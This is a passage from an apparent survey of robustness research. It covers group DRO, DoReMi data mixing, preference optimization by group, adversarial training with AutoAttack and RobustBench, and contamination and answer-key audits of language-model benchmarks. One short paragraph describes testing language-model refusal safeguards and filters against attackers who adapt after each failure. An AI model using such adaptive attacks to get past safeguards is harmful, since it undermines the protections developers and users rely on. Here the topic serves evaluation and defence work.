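"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" concludes that group DRO brings no improvement under standard settings. This fits its results on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points. Stronger regularization made ordinary training much worse for the rare groups of the two image datasets. When a model can't fit every training image, getting the 56 images in the smallest Waterbirds group wrong adds little to its average loss. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group instead, so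 those errors count heavily.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. To allow for this, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, the value that worked best in validation on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 to the loss for the landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

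A simpler way to protect rare groups is to sample every group equally often. After a wider search over settings, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO, so most of the gain there came from balancing the groups. On MultiNLI, equal sampling scored 64.8%, below ordinary training (66.4%) and far below group DRO (77.7%). Group DRO seems most useful when a group's size does not reliably predict its difficulty.

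All these methods were tuned on the Waterbirds validation set, which has the same balance of backgrounds as the test set, an advantage real users may not have. Sagawa and her co-authors expect tuning to be harder and noisier when the validation set is as skewed as the training set.

### Weak groups in zero-shot models

Group DRO's networks started from pretrained weights, so its gains came on top of pretraining. But those weights predated CLIP, and web-scale pretraining might have solved the problem without group DRO.

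Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, tested 11 pretrained models, including CLIP models, on nine benchmarks with known groups. They compared zero-shot use with linear probing and adapters, which take little compute to train and leave the pretrained model unchanged. An adapter is a small two-layer network that transforms the model's representation of an image before it is compared with the class names. The table gives their results in percent for a CLIP ResNet-50.

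| Dataset | Zero-shot, average | Zero-shot, worst group | Linear probe, worst group | Adapter, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.2 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 60.8 |
| CelebA | 81.9 | 74.0 | 11.9 | 36.1 |
| BREEDS Living-17 | 86.7 | 6.0 | 53.3 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 69.9 | 39.1 | 51.3 | 68.8 |

The largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy, 80.7 points, is on BREEDS Living-17, where the groups are kinds of animal within a broader class, such as gibbons and gorillas among the apes. The gap shows that CLIP can fail on part of a class, but it isn't evidence of a spurious correlation. (Zhang and Ré's introduction gives the 6.0% as a CelebA result, but their results table has 74.0% for CelebA.)

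The 55.6-point gap on Waterbirds is better evidence of a spurious correlation. CLIP was not trained on the Waterbirds images, so it probably learned to link waterbirds with water from web photographs, where they usually appear together.

In 2019, group DRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Zero-shot CLIP did worse on both, so by this report's standard it did not make group DRO obsolete. The comparison is a little unfair because zero-shot CLIP had no labelled examples, but the linear probe had them and did even worse on the rare groups. Zero-shot CLIP's 74.0% on CelebA was still far above the 47.8% that ordinary training reached after the wider search. These models date from 2022 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

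Zhang and Ré found that CLIP tends to fail when it represents two groups of the same class very differently. Their method trains an adapter to pull together images of the same class that CLIP represents differently, and to push apart similar-looking images from different classes. The method raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56.0 points over zero-shot use on the nine benchmarks, without group labels for the training data. CLIP's representation therefore contained much of the information needed to classify the rare groups, but the zero-shot classifier didn't use it well.

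### What pretraining can and cannot fix

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) proposes that pretraining helps with some shifts and not others because models can fail in two ways. A model may have to extrapolate to inputs unlike any in its training data, such as night photographs after training on daytime ones. Or the test data may contain nothing new, and the model fails because it learned a misleading pattern from the training data. Waterbirds is an example of the second, since all four groups appear in training.

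Their theory concerns logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. If gradient descent starts from weights w_init, it ends at

ŵ = w*_ref + (the part of w_init that the training data cannot affect)

where w*_ref depends only on the fine-tuning data. As in Kumar and colleagues' example, fine-tuning never changes the weight of an input that is always zero in the training data, so whatever pretraining taught a classifier about darkness survives fine-tuning on daytime photographs. But the background does vary, so training sets its weight to the same value whatever the starting point. If the background predicts the bird in 95% of the images, good pretraining won't stop the classifier from using it.

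The theory is exact only for linear models, so Cohen-Wang and his co-authors tested the idea on neural networks in several ways.

They first made four altered versions of ImageNet. In two of them, the test images contained nothing new. One of these added a colour tint that matched the label in training but not in testing, and the other changed how common each class was. The remaining two versions introduced something new at test time, random tints in one and upside-down images in the other. They fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, one of them CLIP, in three ways each. Pretraining gave almost no effective robustness on the first two versions and a substantial amount on the other two.

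They also compared 55 pretrained models, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained from scratch. On ImageNet-V2, no pretrained model had an effective robustness above 1.80 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion image-text pairs. Some of the same models did far better on ImageNet-Sketch. They then trained a classifier to split the images in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R into those that could pass for ImageNet photographs and those that could not. Pretraining helped much more on the second group. The split depends on the classifier's accuracy, but the result agrees with the cleaner synthetic tests.

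If pretraining and debiasing methods fix different errors, using both should help more than using either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW, a set of satellite images from WILDS that tests models on later years and covers regions unevenly. They combined a pretrained CLIP network with deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the final layer on data balanced across groups. Each technique improved effective robustness, and the combination improved it most. The two also corrected errors on mostly different images. The experiment supports methods like group DRO, though it did not test group DRO itself.

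Their last experiment suggests that better data could replace such methods. They used image editing to pair CelebA photographs of women with copies that had the opposite hair colour, so that only hair predicted the label. A CLIP model fine-tuned on just 64 of these images had high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though none showed men. The same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had little effective robustness. For someone who can identify the bias and remove it, editing a few dozen images may be easier than using group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example.

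### DoReMi: group DRO chooses the training data

Developers of language models face a different problem with groups. They have to decide how much of their training text should come from each source, or domain. The Pile, a public collection, has 22 domains, including web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. Its makers set the proportions by judgement. Other developers had tuned theirs by training models on different mixtures, which takes a lot of compute.

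Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose the proportions, treating each domain as a group. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the existing mixture.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO and record the domain weights at every step.
3. Average those weights, use them as the new mixture and train a large model on it in the ordinary way.

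Some text is hard for any model to predict, so its loss stays high however long a model trains on it, and plain group DRO would keep raising its weight. DoReMi avoids this by using the excess loss, the amount by which the second model's loss exceeds the reference model's. A high excess loss means that the text can be learned but the second model hasn't learned it yet. The weights follow the same exponential rule as before, with a small constant added so that every domain keeps some weight. Xie and colleagues got worse results when they used only the second model's loss or only the reference model's.

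They used small models with 280 million parameters to choose the data mixture for a model with 8 billion. The small models took 8% as much computation as the large one. The new model was 6.5 percentage points more accurate on average over five language tasks than a model trained on the Pile's default proportions, and it reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. The share of general web text rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of biomedical papers from PubMed Central fell from 10.7% to 0.5%. The new model still predicted text from all 22 domains better than the default model did.

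Group DRO was designed to produce a robust model, but Xie and colleagues discard that model and keep only the weights group DRO gave each domain. They use those weights as the training mixture for a new model. At a billion parameters, the model trained with group DRO did worse than an ordinarily trained baseline on all 22 domains. A model of the same size, trained in the ordinary way on the group DRO mixture, beat the baseline on 19 of them.

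The chosen mixture also depended on the size of the small models. When they had a billion parameters instead of 280 million, most of the extra weight went to a different web collection, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture improved less. Xie and colleagues suggest that several mixtures may be local optima.

### Later work on data mixtures

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still run DoReMi, mostly as a baseline for newer methods. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025), *CausalMix* (2026) and *TANDEM* (2026) compare their own ways of choosing a mixture with it, and *GEM* (2026) includes it among the mixing strategies in its main experiments.

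The independent results are less impressive than the original ones. In *DataFlex* (2026), a model with the Llama-3.2-3B architecture, trained on 6 billion tokens (word fragments), scored 25.17% on MMLU with the natural proportions and 25.62% with DoReMi's. A method that adjusts the mixture during training gained 0.79 points. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so all three scores are close to guessing and are weak evidence of which mixture is better. DoReMi did give the lowest overall prediction error on held-out text.

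*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compares three versions of DoReMi, apparently named after the mixture each one started from. At the largest training budget, the "uniform" version had a loss of 1.96 on the ARC science questions, compared with 1.48 for the other two, and it was worse on every other test. DoReMi therefore seems to need a sensible starting mixture, although it was partly meant to supply one. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that DoReMi's weights can swing widely because losses vary from batch to batch, and that getting a stable mixture may require going through a large part of the training data.

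The clearest case of replacement comes from *Olmix*, in which Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI describe how they chose the data for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They train many very small models, each on a different fixed mixture, fit a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and pick the mixture with the best predicted performance. By default, they train 3(m + 1) small models for m domains, which would be 69 for the Pile. They say DoReMi is effective in some settings, but cite an earlier analysis that found its update rule suboptimal and say that using many fixed mixtures is generally considered simpler to implement.

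Their goal also differs from group DRO's, since they minimize the average loss over 52 tasks instead of the loss on the worst group. In their tests, mixtures chosen this way improved performance on those tasks by about 12% over the natural proportions.

Many developers don't use a learned method to set the data mixture. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple rules, such as equal shares or shares in proportion to the amount of text, are still the usual starting point in research and engineering. Private companies mostly don't publish what they do with their largest models.

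### Group-robust preference optimization

Another use of group DRO in language models is closer to its original purpose. Developers often fine-tune a language model on people's choices between two answers. If most of those people come from one group, the model may learn that group's preferences and ignore everyone else's.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. For one pair of answers, the DPO loss is

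−log σ(β · h)

where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β is a constant, and h measures how far fine-tuning has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the model before fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues add a description of the group to each prompt and minimize the loss of the worst group:

minimize over π: max_g L_DPO(π, D_g)

Here π is the language model and D_g is the preference data from group g. The group weights follow group DRO's exponential rule, with a correction for group size.

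They tested a variant with a squared loss on Gemma-2B, a small language model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan on topics such as politics and religion. For each question, the preferred answer was the most common one in that country, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. Averaged over five runs, the method lowered the highest group loss and raised the lowest group accuracy compared with the same training without group weights. It gave more weight to the two groups on which the model had done worst before preference training.

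Ramesh and colleagues say the method has no significant advantage when the groups are equally large and difficult. The experiment also treats each country as having one opinion per question, so people who disagree with the majority in their own country gain nothing from it.

There is little evidence that other researchers have built on this method. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists the method among the uses of group DRO, which it calls "widely adopted". The paper applies distributionally robust optimization to training one model to imitate several others, and modifies it to handle noisy losses.

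### Why the method moved and the test set stayed

Group DRO needs only groups and a loss for each. The groups can be combinations of bird and background, sources of text or the people of five countries, so researchers could apply it to systems that didn't exist in 2019. Waterbirds tests one correlation in one kind of image, so researchers can't use it to choose training text. In this case the method has been applied to more kinds of problem than the test set, the opposite of what the claim about robustness research predicts.

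But the test set was more useful for judging pretrained models. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 92.2% accuracy on it but was wrong on most images in its weakest group. Group DRO, by contrast, changed a good deal as it was adapted to new uses, and newer methods have started to replace it in data mixing. Its history supports the rival view that an old method can become useful again in a later kind of system, though the second use may not last much longer than the first.

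### Survival grades

- Group DRO: reused for another purpose. It chooses training mixtures in DoReMi and protects minority groups in preference training. DoReMi itself now serves mainly as a baseline.
- Waterbirds: in use for its original purpose as of 2022, when Zhang and Ré used it to test CLIP.
- Worst-group accuracy: in use for its original purpose as of 2024. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report it for satellite images and faces, and the same idea underlies the evaluation of preference training by country.

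## Adversarial examples: a case where the problem and the methods both remained

Group DRO trains a model on the worst group in its data. Adversarial training does something similar for each image, training the model on the most damaging small change that a search can find. Both methods predate CLIP. Web-scale pretraining has helped far less with these adversarial changes than with blur or drawings.

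### The worst case and the average case

The usual rule for adversarial examples is that an attacker may change each colour value in an image by at most a small amount ε. The standard limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, so a value stored as a whole number from 0 to 255 can move by at most eight steps. Changes this small should leave the correct label unchanged.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common measure of robustness to such changes:

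E over (x, y) [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here D is the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′, and L is the loss. The measure is the worst loss for each image, averaged over the test images. ImageNet-C tests the average case, so it does not take a maximum.

As a simplified example, suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by +0.01 or −0.01 and decides by the sign of the total. Moving each number up or down by 8/255 at random typically shifts the total by about 0.017, because most of the changes cancel out. Moving each number by the same amount in whichever direction pushes the total toward the wrong sign shifts it by 0.96, about 55 times as far. A model can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail against an attacker.

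Random testing can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. They therefore consider worst-case tests useful even when there is no attacker.

### Adversarial training

Madry and colleagues described the standard form of adversarial training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It puts the worst case into the training objective:

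minimize over θ: E over (x, y) [ max over δ within the limit of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights θ that keep even this loss low. For the inner problem, each training step alters the images in several small moves that raise the loss, pulling back any value that goes past the limit. This search is called projected gradient descent (PGD). For the outer problem, the step then updates the weights in the ordinary way, using the altered images instead of the originals.

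Training on the altered images might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst alteration depends on the weights, which training changes. Madry and colleagues rely on Danskin's theorem, which shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst point can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes that the search finds the true worst point. PGD doesn't guarantee this, but in the paper's experiments the loss fell consistently during training.

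### Why defences looked stronger than they were

Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change, is much harder to measure than accuracy on ImageNet-C, where two people who test the same model get the same score. An exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so testers search for an allowed change to each image that makes the model misclassify it, and count the images for which they find none. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak search makes a weak defence look more effective than it is.

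Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a 2018 conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven relied on making the model's gradients uninformative. The usual search for adversarial examples follows the gradient, so it failed against these defences, but the examples still existed and other searches could find them.

Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into written advice the next year. They ask the makers of a defence to state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, what the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows. By default, testers should assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except a secret that is easy to replace, such as a cryptographic key. Security researchers call this Kerckhoffs' principle. The makers should also devise attacks on their particular defence, because running existing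 attacks with their usual settings, which were tuned against earlier defences, isn't enough. Critics should keep to the stated threat model, since an attack that exceeds its limits doesn't refute the defence's claim.

Researchers soon adopted the advice, but many did not yet follow it well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose makers tested them with attacks designed for them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet when Tramèr and colleagues retested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, all thirteen did substantially worse than claimed. The techniques needed to show this were already well known. Many makers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

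The result shows that a paper's own evaluation, even a conscientious one, was a poor basis for comparing methods. It isn't an estimate of what share of all defences would fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas. They also found that adding a new defence to adversarial training often gave a less robust model than adversarial training alone.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

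Croce and Hein (2020) standardized the test in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the result no longer depends on how well the tester tunes them. Three of the attacks use the model's gradients, and the fourth uses only its outputs.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but two models, and for all but one under a version of the attack that used slightly more computation. For 13 models the reduction was more than 10%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate a test designed for a particular defence, which is compatible with using AutoAttack as a minimum.

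In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard for defences. They fixed the datasets and how much an image could be altered, ran AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting reported scores, and collected the models so that others could test them. To enter, a model must have usable gradients, give the same answer each time it sees the same image, and not solve an optimization problem while classifying. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules bias the leaderboard by excluding some defences that might work, but without them the automatic scores would be unreliable.

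One model's developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and a simple further test lowered it to 7.4%. AutoAttack's search without access to gradients had done much better than its searches with access. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with less information should not have an advantage. AutoAttack now flags models when this happens, and RobustBench invites outside researchers to test them further.

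By 2021 the leaderboard had more than 120 evaluations, and its best entries were still variants of adversarial training with additions such as extra data and weight averaging. Testing defenses in the same way had made it possible to distinguish this family of methods from many that only seemed to work.

### Does scale remove the problem?

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, from 2025, compares 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The researchers altered ImageNet pictures with random colour and brightness changes, two families of geometric mask, and manipulations involving added objects. They also used ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Their measure is the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the change. Averaged over the six categories, it follows

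success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

Each tenfold increase in data therefore goes with a success rate about 3 percentage points lower. The formula gives about 36% for the smallest training set and 23% for the largest, which is roughly 18,000 times bigger. If the formula held beyond this range, the success rate would reach zero only with more than ten million times as many images as the largest set.

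Even this small gain may not come from the data, because larger models usually get more training data. In the study, model size and data size had a correlation of 0.59. When the researchers fitted both together, ten times more data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times more parameters lowered it by 12.5. This split is rough because the study covered only 36 models of many different designs. Data quality also seemed to matter. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million selected images. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it.

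The study also compared models with six people on pictures covered by a geometric mask. The people were more than 93% accurate at every mask strength. At full strength, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognized.

Despite its title, the study provides little evidence about the worst case defined above. None of its six categories involves a search for the most harmful change to a given image, and the researchers leave gradient-based attacks to future work. The results suggest that scale helps moderately with unusual images, though part of the benefit on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R may arise because the models saw similar images in training.

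In the 2026 comparison described earlier, the fine-tuned CLIP models had practically zero accuracy under adversarial attack, despite their web-scale pretraining.

Scale helps when developers combine it with adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites a 2024 study of CIFAR-10 in which robustness rose with network size and the amount of synthetic training data. The study predicted a plateau near 90%, partly because some altered images also fool people. For language models, the same paper cites findings that larger models are not consistently more robust and that extra computing power currently helps attackers more than defenders. It adds that larger models seem to gain more from defensive effort, which could eventually give defenders the advantage.

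### RobustBench in 2026

The model tables in the *RobustBench* software by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues include ordinary networks for comparison. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack, and an ordinary ImageNet network scores 76.52% and 0.00%. The leading models score 73.71% under attack on CIFAR-10 and 59.68% on ImageNet, where attacks may change the image only half as much.

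The top CIFAR-10 model comes from the 2024 study of scale and adversarial training. Hendrycks's 2019 combination of pretraining and adversarial training scores 54.92% in the same table, almost 19 points lower.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) classifies all 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards as adversarially trained. Some also use another technique, such as MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training. Bunzel ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack alone, whereas the RobustBench tables use the lowest accuracy that any accepted test has found. The table compares the two measures for MeanSparse, with robust accuracy in percent. In the first row, the limit applies to the change in each colour value, and in the second it applies to the total change to the image.

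| Leaderboard | MeanSparse, AutoAttack alone | MeanSparse, lowest known | Current leader, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each value | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 87.28 | 84.33 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.78 | 42.25 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet | 62.12 | 58.92 | 59.68 |

MeanSparse ranks first on all four leaderboards by AutoAttack alone, but it lost first place on every one after further testing. The two sets of results differ by only two to three points, so AutoAttack remains a good approximation for models that meet the entry rules. But that difference is larger than the gaps between the top models, so AutoAttack alone would put the wrong model first.

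Robust models are still less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same architecture, by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet according to Bunzel. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy under other kinds of shift. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog, an ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Averaged over all the corruptions, though, adversarial training improves accuracy.

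The newest RobustBench model that Bunzel found dates from 2024, so researchers may be using the leaderboard less to compare new methods. Adversarial examples remain a problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) retested a recent defence that had seemed to offer a new way to achieve high robustness and found that it provided very little. The paper also defends returning to failed ideas, noting that other researchers had tried adversarial training and wrongly dismissed it before it succeeded.

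### Why the method survived here

AugMix and DeepAugment fell out of common use partly because web collections already contain blurred photographs and drawings. Nobody can collect adversarial examples this way, because the harmful change depends on the model under attack, and an attacker can compute a new one for each model. Adversarial training generates these examples at every training step, which collecting more data in advance cannot replace.

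A developer whose training data includes the CIFAR-10 test images gains an unfair advantage on the unaltered pictures, but RobustBench's attack, AutoAttack, still produces new alterations. RobustBench has therefore remained a better test of web-trained models than ImageNet-C, although developers can still tune a defence to that attack.

This case supports a narrower version of the claim about robustness research. Pretraining displaced methods where it provided the benefits they were designed to provide, but elsewhere a method remained in use alongside its benchmark. Only one family of methods survived, however, and most of the defences that researchers proposed in those years failed for reasons unrelated to pretraining.

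The testing rule has carried over to language models more than the training method has. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that check inputs and outputs. Testing these safeguards against a fixed list of known attacks shows only that those attacks fail, as with image defences. In a convincing test, the tester knows how the safeguard works and can change approach after each failure. The fixed limit on how much an attacker may change the input is harder to transfer. A small ε gives reasonable assurance that an image's correct label stays the same, but a request can be reworded completely without changing its meaning. Language models therefore have no obvious equivalent of the standard limits that made RobustBench scores comparable.

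### Survival grades

- Adversarial training: in use for its original purpose. It still leads RobustBench, although the newest entries date from 2024 and its cost in ordinary accuracy may limit its use outside research.
- AutoAttack: in use for its original purpose, as a minimum test. Bunzel still relied on its scores in 2026.
- RobustBench: in use for its original purpose, with few signs of new entries, and reused by Bunzel to measure what robustness costs.
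- Rule of testing a defence against an opponent who knows it: in use for its original purpose, and reused for another in the testing of language-model safeguards.
- Defences that worked by hiding gradients: history only, except as examples of how an evaluation can go wrong.

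## Measurement habits in the testing of language models

The rule that a defence should be tested against an opponent who understands it now applies to language-model safeguards as well as image classifiers. Four other habits familiar from robustness research appear in language-model testing: researchers rebuild old test sets and retest models on them, audit the answer keys, break down average scores, and test safety components on data unlike their training data.

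Robustness research deserves credit for these habits only if it helped to pass them on. The best evidence that it did is a newer paper that credits an older one for its method, or a person who worked on both. A citation in a list of related work is weaker evidence, because researchers can write such a list after designing their study. Some of the habits also have older roots in statistics, software testing and psychometrics (the science of educational and psychological tests).

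### Rebuilding a test: GSM1k

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each can be solved with basic arithmetic, usually in several steps. By mid-2024 the best reported scores were above 95%. But the problems were public, and developers collect training text from the web, so a model might have been trained on the answers. To check this, Zhang, Da and colleagues built GSM1k, a matching set of 1,205 new problems, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

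Paid annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded those for which the two answers differed. Of the 2,108 problems written, 1,419 passed this stage and 1,375 passed a final quality check. Because large numbers are harder for models, the researchers then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

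People could hardly tell the new GSM1k problems from the old GSM8K ones. They picked the new problem out of a group with four old ones 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. The researchers also tested two older models that could not have trained on GSM8K and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. GPT-2's scores are weak evidence of similar difficulty, because even its largest version scored below 1% on both.

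The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models. The last column shows the drop with a different prompt, which uses worked examples from outside GSM8K and asks for the answer in a slightly different format. A negative drop means the model did better on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
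| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop with the standard prompt, and Math-Shepherd had the largest with the other prompt. Scores fell at almost every size in the Phi and Mistral families, while those of the strongest models of the time barely changed. For a single model, a drop of less than about three points could be due to chance. The paper calls its significance test two-tailed, but its p-values are those of a one-tailed test, so the borderline drops are less certain than they look. The prompt can also matter a lot. DeepSeek-Math,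 for example, scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the other, and it showed a drop only with the other prompt.

Every model lost accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but on GSM1k some models lost a lot and others nothing. People found the GSM1k problems no harder than those in GSM8K, so differences in difficulty can't easily explain the uneven losses, and overfitting to GSM8K is the more likely cause.

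Direct copying explains only part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems, assuming that models assign higher probability to text they have trained on. The rank correlation between this probability and the drop was 0.36. Math-Shepherd assigned the text a fairly low probability, but its score still fell a lot. The researchers suspect that its training, which used a second model to grade each step of a solution, leaked information about how to solve the problems. Developers may also have collected similar problems for training, or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8K.

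The strongest models may have generalized well despite seeing the test, or their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and its developer is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. The Llama 3 results fit this explanation, since the 70B model lost much less than the 8B model.

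This habit reached Zhang and colleagues through robustness research. They call the ImageNet-V2 study "a major inspiration," describe their own analysis as similar, and thank Dan Hendrycks, one of the makers of ImageNet-C, for comments. Educational testers have also long written parallel versions of the same exam, and the model of skill and difficulty that Recht and colleagues used for ImageNet-V2 has the same form as models in psychometrics.

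They made one important change, keeping the new problems private. They promised to release them by June 2025, or earlier if three open models built on different base models reached 95%. A private set protects against contamination only while it stays private, and during that time outsiders can't inspect its problems.

### Auditing the answer key

In SWE-bench, a model changes code to fix real problems in open-source software, and the benchmark runs tests to check whether the changes work. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that human developers checked for OpenAI in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them, chosen because models often failed to solve them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI benchmarks, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit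 also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability usefully, and in July 2026 it audited another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that models had trouble solving. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. But a flawed test may accept some correct solutions and reject others, so the ceiling is uncertain. A model that had memorized the original fix could also pass tests that an equally good programmer would fail, which makes the effects of flawed tests and memorization hard to separate.

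Wrong answer keys also hide differences between models. Suppose a model's true accuracy is a and a share e of the questions, spread evenly over the test, reject every correct answer. The model then scores about

a · (1 − e)

With e = 0.164, a model whose true accuracy is 95% scores 79.4%, and one at 50% scores 41.8%. The stronger model loses more, so the gap between them shrinks from 45 points to 37.6. This may be why Volkov and colleagues' new ImageNet labels raised the scores of multimodal language models more than those of older classifiers.

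Epoch AI also had to correct a benchmark of its own, FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at its launch in 2025. Each problem is therefore worth more than two percentage points, so a few bad answers can change which of two models with close scores appears better.

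Errors are common even in easy problems. Zhang and colleagues had removed about a third of GSM1k's draft problems by the end of the second-solver stage, although the problems needed only school arithmetic. They did this before testing any model, whereas OpenAI and Epoch AI found many of their errors after the scores were in use.

The link between these audits and robustness research is only a resemblance. Borji found wrong labels in ObjectNet in 2020, and Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet in 2026, too late to have inspired OpenAI's first audit. Examiners routinely check answer keys, and software testers have long dealt with tests that reject correct programs. OpenAI's coding audits fit the software-testing tradition at least as well as the history of ImageNet.

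### Looking beneath the average

Waterbirds showed that a high average can hide a group on which a model mostly fails. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) looks for a similar problem in language-model benchmarks. It examines whether a benchmark's overall score fairly represents a model's performance across the different kinds of question in it.

Worst-group accuracy requires someone to define the groups in advance. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead derive them from the model's behaviour. For each pair of questions, they compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, then cluster questions with similar probabilities. They compute a score called HARMONY from the size and accuracy of each cluster.

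Let wᵢ be the share of questions in cluster i, aᵢ the model's accuracy on it, and μ the average accuracy. Each cluster gets a weight

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ · exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

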